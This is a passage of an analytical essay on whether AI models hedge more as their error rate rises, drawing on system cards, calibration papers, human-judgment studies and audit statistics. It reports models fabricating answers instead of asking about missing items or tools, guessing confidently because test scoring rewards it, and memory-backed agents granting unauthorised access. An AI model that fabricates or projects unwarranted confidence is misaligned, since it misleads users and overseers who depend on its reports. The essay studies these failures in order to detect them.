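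Twelve days later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (the same underlying model with different safeguards) showed the opposite pattern. Mythos 5 got more questions right than Opus 4.8, but on three of the four tests it also got more wrong. On those three tests it therefore abstained less, so it gave this warning less often even though it made more errors.

Hedging seems to fall there while errors rise, but the error rate is a share of all questions, not of the claims the model made. Suppose an old model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 15 wrong, and declines 45. A new one gets 60 right and 20 wrong, and declines 20. Wrong answers rise from 15 to 20 per 100 questions, but the share of answers that are wrong falls from 27 to 25 percent, so a reader of the new model's answers is slightly better off. Mythos 5 may have improved in this way, since its right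 answers minus its wrong ones came to well above the figure for Opus 4.8 on all four tests.

A later update gives a clearer example. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right and more wrong answers, with a slightly lower score for right answers minus wrong ones. The additional wrong answers therefore outnumbered the additional right ones. If Mythos 5 was right more often than wrong, the share of answers that were wrong also rose. The change was small, but it fits the third outcome under either way of counting errors.

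Prompts with something missing produce a larger change. Anthropic tested the models on 500 prompts that referred to an attachment, an earlier conversation or some other item that was not there. The honest response was to ask for it. Opus 4.8 invented a response 9 percent of the time, and Mythos 5 did so 18 percent of the time. On another 500 prompts, which asked for a tool that the model did not have, the rate rose from 5 to 13 percent. Anthropic attributes the increases to Mythos 5 being more inclined to attempt an answer than to decline.

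In these cases too, abstention, the substitute for hedging, falls while errors rise. But abstentions and errors are less independent than hedges and errors would be, because every time a model invents a response instead of asking, there is one more error and one fewer request. The scores also don't show whether an invented response was hedged, so abstention figures would miss any warning the wording gave the user.

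A model can become more knowledgeable without becoming correspondingly more willing to admit ignorance. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience, one of the four factual tests, but 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it could have declined or admitted ignorance. For the later Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. This finding is more directly about wording than the abstention ranking is, but it is not a comparison of how often two versions hedge.

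### Fine-tuning and repeated audits

Fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, can change how readily a model expresses doubt. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) examines models that other developers had adapted to French or Greek, using solvable and unsolvable mathematics problems. Abstention again stands in for hedging, and is correct only when a problem has no solution. With one of the prompts, the French and Greek models each abstained most in the language they had been adapted to. In that language, they declined more unsolvable problems but also more solvable ones.

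Adaptation therefore seems to have lowered the threshold for abstaining in the target language as a whole. A user who saw more abstentions in Greek could not have concluded that more of the problems were unsolvable. The comparison doesn't establish a rise in errors, so it isn't one of the three outcomes, but it does show how fine-tuning could make a warning more common without any increase in what it warns about.

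Similarly, Gani and colleagues found that training on reasoning traces made Llama 3.1 8B's wording sound less sure without lowering its measured confidence. Neither study shows what happens to hedging when fine-tuning, for instance on outdated medical advice, makes a model less accurate.

Yearly audits of the same commercial assistants would come closest to what ordinary users experience, because they would capture new versions, new system prompts and changes in the questions people ask. None of the studies above is an audit of this kind. An audit that recorded only right answers, wrong answers and refusals could not show whether hedging rises with the error rate, because it would count a wrong answer that begins with "I think" the same as one stated flatly.

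## Why the amount of hedging can stay the same

When a model's error rate rises, its hedging often rises too little to warn readers, and sometimes doesn't rise at all. There are at least four possible explanations, and more than one can be true at once. Each fits some kinds of shift better than others.

### Hedging as a matter of style

Post-training might teach a model roughly how much to hedge, much as it teaches the model how long an answer should be. If so, and if the model's doubt affects only which claims it hedges, the model wouldn't hedge more when it made more errors. It would behave like the writer who always hedges the shakiest 15 percent of claims.

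There is good evidence that post-training affects the amount of hedging. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) took 96 answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, and reworded them without changing the claims. They changed wording such as "there is" to "there appears to be" and added openings such as "Based on the visual information in the image". Three AI judges scored the rewritten answers higher, by 0.17 to 0.20 points on averages of a little over 2.

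In pairs of answers that AI judges had already ranked, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. After training on these preferences, LLaVA used 2.3 times as many hedges as before. The preferred answers may also have been better in other ways, but the rewriting test shows that the judges reward the wording itself.

Post-training can also make a model's wording more certain. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-3 and Llama 2 models from different stages of training. Those not trained on human feedback used more phrases of doubt than of certainty, and those trained on it did the reverse.

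The idea that doubt affects only where the hedges go is harder to defend. The hedging rate clearly rose when Sadi and colleagues removed a key detail from their questions, which couldn't happen if the amount of hedging were fixed. Still, some evidence suggests that expressions of uncertainty depend on things other than doubt. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reports that models in one experiment were less likely to explain probabilities when the user sounded anxious or the situation was severe.

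This objection doesn't apply to a weaker version of the explanation, in which training could set a usual amount of hedging and doubt could move the total up or down from there, but not by enough to match the change in errors. This would also explain why models with similar error rates hedge such different shares of their claims. It doesn't predict how far the total will move in a given case.

### Grading that rewards guessing

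Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame hallucination on the tests that developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a better expected score than "I don't know". Developers want their models to score well, so models learn to answer however unsure they are.

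The researchers checked ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at most. As an example of confident guessing, they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

Their proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to announce the penalty in the question. The test states a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has a chance p of being right, its expected score is:

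> p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t, so answering pays only when the model is surer than the threshold. The table shows the expected score for answers with three different chances of being right:

| Threshold and penalty | 90% likely to be right | 60% likely | 30% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty (t = 0) | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| t = 0.5, lose 1 point | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.40 |
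| t = 0.75, lose 3 points | 0.60 | −0.60 | −1.80 |
| t = 0.9, lose 9 points | 0.00 | −3.00 | −6.00 |

(Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but their formula gives 3.)

The top row shows how a warning sign can stay the same as errors increase. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of getting each question right in one set and a 30 percent chance in a harder set. Without a penalty for wrong answers, the best policy is to answer every question in both sets, so refusals stay at zero while the error rate rises from 10 to 70 percent. With a penalty of 1 point, the best policy is to answer all the easier questions and decline all the harder ones.

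It is less clear how strongly this incentive shapes real models. Kalai and colleagues reprint results showing that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. These results fit their argument but don't show that test scores caused the change. Models also decline to answer more often than the incentive alone would predict, as they did on the incomplete questions that Sadi and colleagues asked. Some tests now penalize wrong answers, including the factual tests on which Anthropic reports right answers minus wrong ones.

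A bigger problem here is that the argument is about declining to answer, not hedging. A grader who checks only the content will give "I think it opened in 1890" and "It opened in 1890" the same score. Such grading gives a model no reason to drop its hedges or to add more when it is less sure.

### Whether raters dislike hedges

People's preferences could discourage hedging, though test scores don't. Zhou and colleagues looked for a preference against hedging in four datasets of preferred and rejected texts that other developers had used to train a reward model. Phrases of doubt appeared in 5.02 percent of the rejected texts and 4.47 percent of the preferred ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose texts with such phrases 9 percent less often than plain ones.

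The difference is small and comes from counting words in existing data. Nobody showed raters the same text with and without a hedge, so the hedged texts may have lost because they were less complete or less accurate.

The researchers' test of the reward model itself is more convincing. They gave it questions about capital cities, each followed only by the beginning of an answer, such as "I think it's". Plain beginnings scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86. Since the beginnings named no city, the differences in score could only have come from the wording. A language model trained to maximize these scores would learn to avoid hedges regardless of its confidence.

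Liang and colleagues found the opposite preference in much newer AI judges, although their rewriting combined hedges with stock openings, and either could have raised the scores. A general dislike of hedges is therefore unlikely to be the full explanation. More relevant here, both results indicate that a judge can reward or punish a hedge without considering whether the claim warrants one.

A dislike of hedges would also better explain why a model rarely hedges than why its amount of hedging stays the same. A model that rarely hedges could still hedge twice as often on hard questions. But hedging less overall does make any increase harder to notice. When errors tripled in the earlier example, the model produced 30 more hedges per 1,000 claims. If training had made it hedge both true and false claims half as often, it would have produced only 15 more.

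### Errors that bring no doubt

Many causes of a global shift add errors without lowering the model's confidence in its claims, so the amount of hedging can stay the same.

The clearest example is when facts change but the model's answers don't. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false, and hedges 115 of them. Over the next two years, 200 of its true claims go out of date because officials leave office, companies merge and prices change. If someone asks the same questions again and the model gives the same answers, it still hedges 115 claims, but the number of false claims has risen from 100 to 300. If the model hedged the outdated claims as often as the claims that stayed true, the error rate among its unhedged claims rises from 8.5 to about 29 percent.

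This needs no experiment, because an unchanged model that receives the same input has no way to reflect the change. But the input may differ. Many chatbots receive the current date or can search the web, so they could hedge more on claims that have had time to go out of date, though how well they do this is an open question. Sadi and colleagues planned to include 30 questions about developments after the models' training data ended, but didn't run them.

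If most of the writing on a subject repeats the same misconception, a model can learn it as thoroughly as it learns a fact. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which models reproduced errors from their training data, though they add that post-training reduces some common misconceptions.

Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that a model has trouble with facts that follow no pattern and appear only once in its training data. If 20 percent of birthdays appear only once, they expect a model fresh from its first stage of training to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. These wrong answers tend to vary when the question is repeated, as the three dates for Kalai's birthday did, so repeated answers will show that the model is unsure. Its confidence should therefore drop when the questions become more obscure, even if its wording hides this, but might not drop when they move to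 a subject full of misconceptions.

False sources are the least certain case. A model that reads a document with a wrong figure can repeat the figure, and the small models that Goel and colleagues tested continued from planted errors without hedging in standard mode. In *Not One Belief* (2026), however, models' stated confidence fell by 0.17 after a misleading attempt to persuade them, although the paper had predicted a rise.

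False information can therefore affect at least the numerical confidence a model gives when asked. This seems most likely when the information conflicts with something the model has learned or already generated. If a document gives a false revenue figure for an obscure company, there may be no such conflict, and the model then has no basis for giving the figure lower confidence.

### No record of past errors

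A language model normally answers from its training and the text it is given, which doesn't include a record of which recent answers were wrong. If its error rate doubles this month, nothing in the next question reflects the change, so the model can't hedge more in response. A weather forecaster, by contrast, finds out the next day whether it rained and can become more cautious after a run of bad forecasts.

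A user may correct the model several times in one conversation, and some software keeps notes from earlier conversations. But most users don't check most answers, so these records would leave out many errors.

The best reply is that a model doesn't need a record if it can recognise a hard setting from the prompt. A doctor on the first day in a new clinic can see that the cases are unusual without having misdiagnosed any of them. The requests for clarification that Sadi and colleagues recorded suggest that models can do something similar, but the results for each model show the limits of this ability:

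| Model | Asked for clarification or refused, incomplete questions | Error rate, clear questions | Error rate, incomplete questions | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.1% | 41.7% | 60.0% | 18.3 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 35.9% | 34.5% | 50.5% | 16.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 31.7% | 40.0% | 55.7% | 15.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32.4% | 38.6% | 50.0% | 11.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 35.2% | 40.7% | 43.5% | 2.8 |

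All five models asked for clarification or refused about equally often, but the error rate among the answers they attempted rose by 3 to 18 points. The requests seem to have depended on what was wrong with the question rather than on how badly the model would have answered it. Five models are too few to be sure of this, and each attempted a different selection of the incomplete questions, which affects its error rate.

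The reply therefore holds for shifts that are visible in the prompt, such as a missing detail, a less familiar language or an obviously specialist subject. It fails when facts have gone out of date or an update has made the model less accurate, because the prompt doesn't show these changes.

Even when a model identifies a hard question, it still needs an estimate of how much less reliable it is on questions of that kind. Developers could train it to make this estimate using its own past results. But those results would come from an earlier version of the model, and further training could make them misleading.

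### A worked case: natural language autoencoders

Hedges can have a meaning unrelated to whether a claim is reliable, as they do in the output of natural language autoencoders, which are models trained to describe another model's internal states in words. Anthropic introduced its version in May 2026 (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*) and has used it to look for reasoning that a model leaves out of its answers.

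An autoencoder of this kind has two parts. The first takes the described model's internal state at one point in a text and produces a short description of it. The second is trained to reconstruct the state from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions but doesn't directly reward true claims, and many of the claims in the descriptions are false. For a text about a Korean dynasty, for example, a description may name a historical source that the text never mentions.

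Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started the process by having Claude Opus 4.5 write example descriptions. It read texts that broke off partway and described what a language model would be considering as it predicted the next word. They told it to use words like "often" and "typically" "when the model faces uncertainty", where "the model" is the one being described. A description such as "often followed by a noun" therefore means that the described model is unsure what comes next, not necessarily that the description itself is doubtful.

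The described model stays the same while the autoencoder trains, so its uncertainty about a given text stays the same too. A hedge that reports this uncertainty correctly may help the reconstruction. There is no reason to expect more of these hedges if the descriptions become less accurate.

The evidence on accuracy is mixed, but none of it shows that the standard training makes ordinary descriptions more truthful. In Anthropic's study, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Lek, Xia and colleagues repeated the training with three open models in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), and unsupported content grew by up to 11 percentage points. In the versions they selected for comparison, the source text did not support 78 to 84 percent of claims. Zhang and Turner found in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*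 (2026) that the share of plausible claims fell from 21 to 7.6 percent in one small model. Lek and colleagues used a different model, Qwen3.6, to write their starting examples, so hedges in their descriptions may have a different origin.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues noticed that one style from the starting examples, Claude's short paragraphs with bold headings, persisted throughout training. This supports the idea that hedging could also persist as a habit. In a counterexample, Zhang and Turner added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every starting example. The autoencoder learned to repeat the sentence, but further training removed it completely in fewer than 100 steps.

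A simple word list would have counted the "I think" in that sentence as a hedge in every description. Zhang and Turner suggest that the sentence disappeared because descriptions had a strict length limit and it took up space without helping the reconstruction. Chatbot training doesn't usually penalize a few extra words so heavily, so useless hedges may survive longer there.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used a judge model to penalise false claims throughout training. The autoencoder's descriptions contained fewer false claims but became "vague and hedgy". For a text about a Korean language programme, the standard autoencoder's description wrongly mentioned a club at Loyola Chicago, while the description from the one trained with the penalty mentioned a "likely university setting". When they instead rewarded accuracy only during a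 short final phase, claims became more accurate and the judge's vagueness rating rose just from 3.2 to 3.6.

With the prolonged penalty, hedging apparently went up while errors went down, so someone who took more hedging as a sign of more errors would have wrongly concluded that errors had increased. Part of the change was also not hedging in the strict sense, since writing "university" instead of naming one makes the claim broader without expressing doubt about it.

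Nobody seems to have counted hedges in any of these studies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues graded false claims and writing quality. Lek and colleagues had judges score usefulness, support from the source text and writing defects, and Bazzani and Mossing rated vagueness. The case therefore shows that errors can rise during training and gives a reason to expect that hedging won't rise with them, but it doesn't establish that the amount of hedging stayed the same. Anthropic has published trained autoencoders for several open models, so other researchers could check whether it did.

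### The hard–easy effect in people

People also adjust their confidence too little when questions get harder, a pattern psychologists call the hard–easy effect. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described it in *Do Those Who Know More Also Know More about How Much They Know?* (1977). In one task, people judged whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. They did little better than guessing but were considerably more confident than their accuracy justified. On very easy questions, people tended to be underconfident.

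Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky argued in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992) that people focus on how strongly evidence points one way and give too little weight to how reliable it is. A glowing reference can make an employer confident about a candidate even if references generally predict performance poorly. When evidence is less reliable, people can still find it just as striking, so their confidence falls less than their accuracy.

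Language models, like people, are overconfident on hard questions. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), the main models tested answered only 16 to 29 percent of ten-option multiple-choice questions correctly. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy, so it was at least 76 percent. However, the models expressed this confidence as numbers rather than as hedges, and showing the hard–easy effect would also require a comparison with easy questions.

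The resemblance doesn't show that the causes are the same. Griffin and Tversky explain the human effect by how people weigh evidence, while a model's hedging also depends on which wording its judges preferred during training. In the human effect, confidence falls too little, which fits the small rise in hedging on incomplete questions but not GPT-4o's answers in Mandarin, where strong wording became more common as accuracy fell.

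Part of the human effect may also come from how researchers group questions. If they call a question hard because few people in the study got it right, the hard group will include some questions on which people were just unlucky. Accuracy in that group will look too low for the confidence people expressed. Before any model answered, Sadi and colleagues decided which questions would lack a detail, so this kind of grouping can't explain the rise in unhedged errors they found.

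## What readers can infer and what would reveal a shift

Readers see an answer but not the hit rate, false-alarm rate or error rate behind it. The value of a hedge therefore also depends on how readers use it and whether they have any way to know that its meaning has changed.

### Well-placed and badly placed hedges

*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* tested readers with a puzzle. One player sees a target pattern and describes the pieces it needs. An AI system sees the available pieces but not the target, places one and reports what it has done. The researchers showed recordings of these exchanges to 210 people in the UK, who decided whether to accept each placement or step in. The system had chosen the right piece only about 36 percent of the time. Each person saw one of five versions:

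| What people saw | Accepted right placements | Accepted wrong placements |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong placements | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

People who saw only the original messages couldn't tell right placements from wrong ones. A precise description helped because they could compare it with the player's request. For the third version, the researchers used the answer key to hedge about half of the wrong placements and none of the right ones. Acceptance of the hedged errors fell from 59 percent with the description alone to 34 percent, a statistically significant drop.

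A real system has no answer key, so in the fourth version the hedges depended on the model's own uncertainty, which the researchers measured by asking it for the probability that each piece was the intended one. Of these hedges, 69 percent fell on wrong placements, but about 64 percent of all placements were wrong, so random hedges would have done almost as well. Acceptance of hedged wrong placements fell from 57 to 41 percent, which could easily be chance (p = 0.22). Acceptance of hedged right placements fell from 87 to 49 percent, although the researchers did not test that difference separately.

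Acceptance of the errors these hedges missed rose from 56 to 62 percent. People may have taken the absence of a hedge as reassurance, but the researchers gave no test or margin of error for this comparison. With only about 42 people per version, even a 16-point difference on the hedged errors wasn't significant, so a 6-point difference is weak evidence. In the version based on the answer key, acceptance of unhedged errors instead fell from 51 to 37 percent.

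Both kinds of hedge made the system sound about equally unsure. People had little basis for treating the two differently, because nobody told them which placements had been right.

The researchers also made the task harder in two ways and measured the model's uncertainty again. When they made the instructions vaguer, the error rate rose from 0 to 77 percent and measured uncertainty more than doubled. When they added similar-looking pieces, the error rate rose from 19 to 50 percent but uncertainty barely changed, because the model often moved most of its confidence to a single wrong piece instead of dividing it among the similar ones. Hedges based on this uncertainty would have increased with vague instructions but hardly at all with similar-looking pieces.

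### Learning what one speaker means by "probably"

Someone who uses the same chatbot every day might learn to interpret its hedges. People learn to interpret each other's, as Schuster and Degen showed in *I know what you're probably going to say* (2020). Participants watched videos of an adult telling a child whether a gumball machine would give her the colour she wanted. When 60 percent of the gumballs were that colour, a cautious speaker said "You might get a blue one" and a confident speaker said "You'll probably get a blue one".

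After 25 of these scenes, participants inferred a higher chance from the cautious speaker's "might" or "probably" than from the confident speaker's. *Speaker-specific adaptation to variable use of uncertainty expressions* (2019) found that listeners can form separate expectations for different speakers. Some people adapt more than others, according to *Working memory updating modulates adaptation to speaker-specific use of uncertainty expressions*.

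Learning about a particular speaker is useful as long as the speaker stays the same. If a company replaces the model behind a chatbot without announcing it, readers will apply what they learned about the old model to the new one. They may also have little chance to correct themselves, because they often never find out whether a claim was true. Participants in the gumball experiment could see the machine, so they could compare each word with the actual proportion.

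Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested what people can learn when they do find out. In each of 50 rounds, 200 participants used an AI's numerical confidence to judge whether its answer was right, and then immediately saw the outcome. When the AI was overconfident, their judgments were right 55 percent of the time in the first ten rounds and 87 percent in the last ten. Li and Steyvers describe the learning with this formula:

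> log(v/(1 − v)) = b + w × log(c/(1 − c))

Here c is the AI's stated confidence, v is the person's estimate of the chance that the AI is right, b is the person's baseline trust, and w is how strongly the person responds to differences in stated confidence. After each round, the person adjusts b and w according to the gap between v and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

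A global shift can require a change in b alone. If the hit rate and false-alarm rate stay constant, a rise in the error rate from 10 to 30 percent divides the odds that a claim is true by about 3.9, whether or not the claim is hedged. A reader should then lower b by about 1.35 and leave w as it is. The experiment suggests that people can learn this kind of correction, but under the formula they need feedback to do so. Without an outcome, there is no gap to learn from, so b stays at its old value after the model gets worse.

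Readers would probably learn from hedges more slowly than participants did in this experiment, because the AI's confidence was unusually informative. Someone who used it perfectly would have been right 97 percent of the time. The AI's reliability never changed partway through, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly people notice a shift. In one condition, higher confidence meant that the AI was more likely to be wrong, and 44 percent of participants failed to learn this. Some readers may find it similarly hard to give up an interpretation that used to be right.

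Discovered errors can damage trust even if the speaker hedged. Collins and Hahn (2020), in *We might be wrong*, studied how people revise their opinion of a speaker after learning whether a claim was true. Phrases such as "I suspect that" and "I might be wrong, but I think" gave the speaker no clear protection. Readers may therefore become more sceptical of a chatbot if they discover enough of its errors, but undiscovered errors have no such effect.

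### Hedges that disappear in memory

Sometimes the reader of a hedge is another AI system, or the same one later. Many AI agents, which carry out tasks over several steps, save notes from earlier conversations. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested mem0 and LangMem, two products that condense conversations into stored facts. Both turned tentative remarks into confident statements every time. For example, "a user mentioned Alice was promoted" became "Alice's clearance is admin". A memory that stored the original words did not do this.

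The missing hedges would have affected what agents did. Kwon gave five models a memory containing false information about Alice's permissions, then asked them to decide on requests for access to a computer system. With an unhedged memory that Alice was an administrator, every model wrongly granted 81 percent of the requests. With a memory that she was "probably" an administrator, two Claude models granted none and the other three granted 24 to 40 percent.

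Kwon also tested information that had been true but went out of date. Alice was an administrator early in a conversation but later lost the role. When the conversation mentioned this change, both products updated their notes and the agent granted no unauthorised requests. When the change happened outside the conversation, the agent wrongly granted 69 percent of requests with mem0 and 75 percent with LangMem. These results show how a memory can present outdated facts without any hedge or sign of their age, but they come from only 16 requests per product in invented situations, so they don't measure how common the problem is in practice. A memory that removes every hedge has a hedging rate of zero, regardless of its error rate.

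Keeping the original wording preserves existing hedges, but it doesn't add one when a plain statement goes out of date. A label saying the information was unverified stopped only some of the wrong decisions. An instruction not to trust the memory stopped nearly all of them, but it also made the agents refer every request to someone else when the memory was correct. Giving the agents a directory of current permissions to check worked better, and the three models tested then made every decision correctly. However, the directory was always right, and a second source that was also out of date wouldn't have helped.

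### Retraining a model to hedge

Developers can also try to improve the hedges. A method for doing this can help reveal a shift in the overall error rate only if it still works after that rate has changed.

One approach is to train a model on answers that already contain suitable hedges. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024), in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, based these hedges on the model's own measured confidence. Band and colleagues (2024) applied a related method to long answers with many claims, adding reinforcement learning to make the hedges match how often the claims were right.

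Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, train a model to hedge without using an answer key. The model answers each question ten times. For each answer, they calculate the share of the other nine that don't contradict it and convert that share into a phrase. A share above 0.9 becomes "certain", 0.55 to 0.7 becomes "likely" and 0.2 to 0.3 becomes "unlikely". A second model works the phrase into the answer. They then train the original model on the hedged answers so that it learns to hedge suitably without answering ten times.

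They trained three small models on answers to 5,654 questions. The models' faithfulness score, cMFG, rose from about 0.52 to between 0.71 and 0.79, a larger gain than Liu and colleagues typically got from prompting alone. A model that always uses the same wording can score about as high, but these models varied their hedges. One of them, OLMo 2 13B, used "impossible" in 34 percent of its answers, "likely" in 6 percent and "certain" in 2 percent. Some answers were odd, such as "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us", but a reader would still know not to rely on the name.

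This method should respond to some global shifts. If questions become more obscure and the model's answers start to vary, its hedges should get stronger. Some indirect evidence for this comes from OLMo 2 13B, which was right on 22 percent of one set of questions and 66 percent of another, yet had almost the same faithfulness score on both. However, the researchers didn't report how often it hedged on each set.

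Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't help when the model is confidently wrong, for instance because a fact has gone out of date. After an update, hedging learned from the old version's answers may not suit the new version.

### Rewriting hedges to match accuracy

Instead of retraining the model, developers can rewrite its answers. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, start with a measure of confidence, such as agreement among 20 answers to the same question. They then use questions with known answers to work out how this confidence relates to accuracy. If answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right only 70 percent of the time, the correction should lower 0.9 to about 0.7. The correction has nearly the same form as the formula for human learning:

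> log(corrected/(1 − corrected)) = b + w × log(original/(1 − original))

The system searches a list of hedging phrases for the five that best match the corrected confidence. Another language model then uses these phrases to rewrite the answer. Since the correction is based on right and wrong answers, the hedges reflect accuracy as well as agreement.

Yeh and colleagues fitted the correction to 30 percent of each question set and tested it on the rest. When it used agreement among answers, the correction reduced the calibration error of the wording by 45 to 59 percent. A correction fitted to one question set and applied to another without refitting still reduced the error by 30 to 62 percent. These results are encouraging, although language models rather than people judged how confident the wording sounded.

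A correction can carry over from one setting to another when the model's confidence is wrong in the same direction in both. If the model is overconfident about both history and medicine, a correction learned from history questions will probably help with medicine too. The correction may still be too small, and a smaller calibration error doesn't mean the hedges are now accurate.

The correction fails when accuracy falls but the measured confidence stays the same. Suppose the error rate rises from 10 to 30 percent and the new errors have the same range of confidence as the old ones. The system will still rewrite some claims to sound 80 percent certain, but only about 51 percent of them will be true. Fixing this requires a new value of b, and therefore newly checked claims. A human reader would need the same kind of feedback to adjust to the change.

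### Less specific claims with a guarantee

A model can also reduce its errors by making its claims less specific. For example, "The bridge opened in the 1890s" is less likely to be wrong than "The bridge opened in 1890". Unlike hedging in the strict sense, this can come with a statistical guarantee about the error rate.

In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) generate 100 answers to a question and group those with the same meaning. They start with the most common answer and add similar ones to form larger and larger sets. For each set, a language model then writes a claim broad enough to cover it. If the answers to a question about a date were 2020, 2019 and 2016, the first claim might be "2020" and the next "around 2020".

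To set how broad the final claim should be, the researchers check claims of different breadths against known answers in a calibration set. They then pick a setting at which statistical tests show, with only a small risk of being wrong, that the error rate is below a chosen limit. In experiments on two sets of questions, accuracy on new questions stayed within the guaranteed range.

Making a claim vaguer can make it more accurate but less useful. Jiang and colleagues trained a model to rewrite claims in this way. At one setting, it replaced a man's full date of birth with the year. At a stricter setting, it wrote that he was "born on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate".

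The guarantee depends on new questions coming from the same population as the calibration set. Jiang and colleagues met this condition by splitting each set of questions at random. A global shift can break this condition. The method may still adapt if harder questions produce more varied answers, because the claims will then become broader. But if the model repeats one outdated answer 100 times, the claim will stay specific and the guarantee won't apply. Readers couldn't detect this from the answer alone; someone would need to check claims from the new setting.

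### Checking a fresh sample of claims

Checking a random sample of recent claims avoids this problem because it measures the current error rate directly, whether or not the model's confidence has changed. It can also take surprisingly little work.

Suppose a model's error rate has long been 10 percent and an auditor wants to know if it rises to 20 percent. The auditor checks a fixed number of claims and raises an alarm if too many are false. The threshold must be high enough that bad luck rarely triggers it. With independent claims, the chances are:

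| Claims checked | False claims that trigger an alarm | Chance of an alarm if the error rate is still 10% | Chance of an alarm if it is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 or more | 2% | 56% |
| 100 | 16 or more | 4% | 87% |
| 200 | 28 or more | 4% | 99% |

A sample of 100 claims is therefore enough to detect most such rises. At ten minutes per claim, checking them would take about 17 hours. If the hit rate were 25 percent and the false-alarm rate 10 percent, counting hedges would require about 3,900 claims to do equally well. It would also work only if neither rate had changed.

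The calculation assumes that the auditor already knows the old error rate. If both the old and new rates must be estimated from samples, each sample needs about 157 claims for an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. The claims should also come from different answers, because one misunderstanding can cause several errors in the same answer. If the auditor took five claims from each answer and errors in the same answer had a correlation of 0.3, the auditor would need about 220 claims to match 100 independent ones.

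An audit can also miss a shift that affects only some users. Suppose 10 percent of a chatbot's claims are about medicine, and the error rate for those claims rises from 10 to 30 percent. The overall error rate rises only to 12 percent, and an audit of 100 claims would raise an alarm about one time in seven. A company that wants to protect people asking medical questions has to sample medical claims separately.

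The sample has to be random, too. User complaints are useful, but they leave out errors that nobody noticed. Using another language model to check claims would save time, but someone would have to measure its accuracy again after each update. An audit detects a shift only after it has happened. With monthly audits, a model could be giving less accurate answers for several weeks before anyone found out.

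### Publishing the error rate

An audit helps readers only if they learn the result. A company could display the latest error rate next to each answer, ideally for the answer's subject and with the date of the audit. Readers could then combine that rate with the hedges in the answer.

If a model hedged 25 percent of its false claims and 10 percent of its true ones, for example, and 20 percent of all its claims were false, then about 38 percent of its hedged claims and 17 percent of its unhedged ones would be false.

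The hit and false-alarm rates could also be out of date, and a small audit can't update them reliably. A sample of 100 claims from this model would contain only about 13 hedged ones, too few to estimate well how often hedged claims are wrong. The estimate of the overall error rate would be more reliable than any estimate of how likely a particular hedged claim now is to be wrong.

Readers may not do this arithmetic, but even a rough adjustment would be better than none. They might pay attention to an accuracy figure. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* describes an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which a system's observed accuracy affected people's decisions more than its stated confidence did. A separate test is needed to find out whether a published error rate would have the same effect. An old figure could falsely reassure readers after an update has made the model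 worse.

### Declining to answer

A model can avoid some errors by declining to answer when its confidence is low. Declining is the extreme case of making a claim less specific, since a claim broad enough to cover every possibility gives the reader no information. Abstaining is easier to notice than hedging, but tests that reward guessing discourage it.

Abstention works after a shift only if the new errors come with lower confidence. The puzzle experiments show both possibilities. As instructions became vaguer, the rate at which GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 placed a piece fell by over 20 percentage points at each step. When the researchers added similar-looking pieces, the models made many more mistakes but, with one small exception, placed pieces about as often as before. Relying on the models to abstain when they were likely to be wrong would have given a user some protection from errors caused by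 vague instructions, but almost none from those caused by similar-looking pieces.

### Hedging more everywhere

If a model is making more errors, developers could make it hedge more. This would be easy and might make readers more cautious at first. But unless the additional hedges fall mainly on false claims, each hedge becomes less informative.

Take the earlier model that hedges 25 of its 100 false claims and 90 of its 900 true ones, and suppose the developers add hedges to a random 40 percent of the claims that had none:

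| | Before | After |
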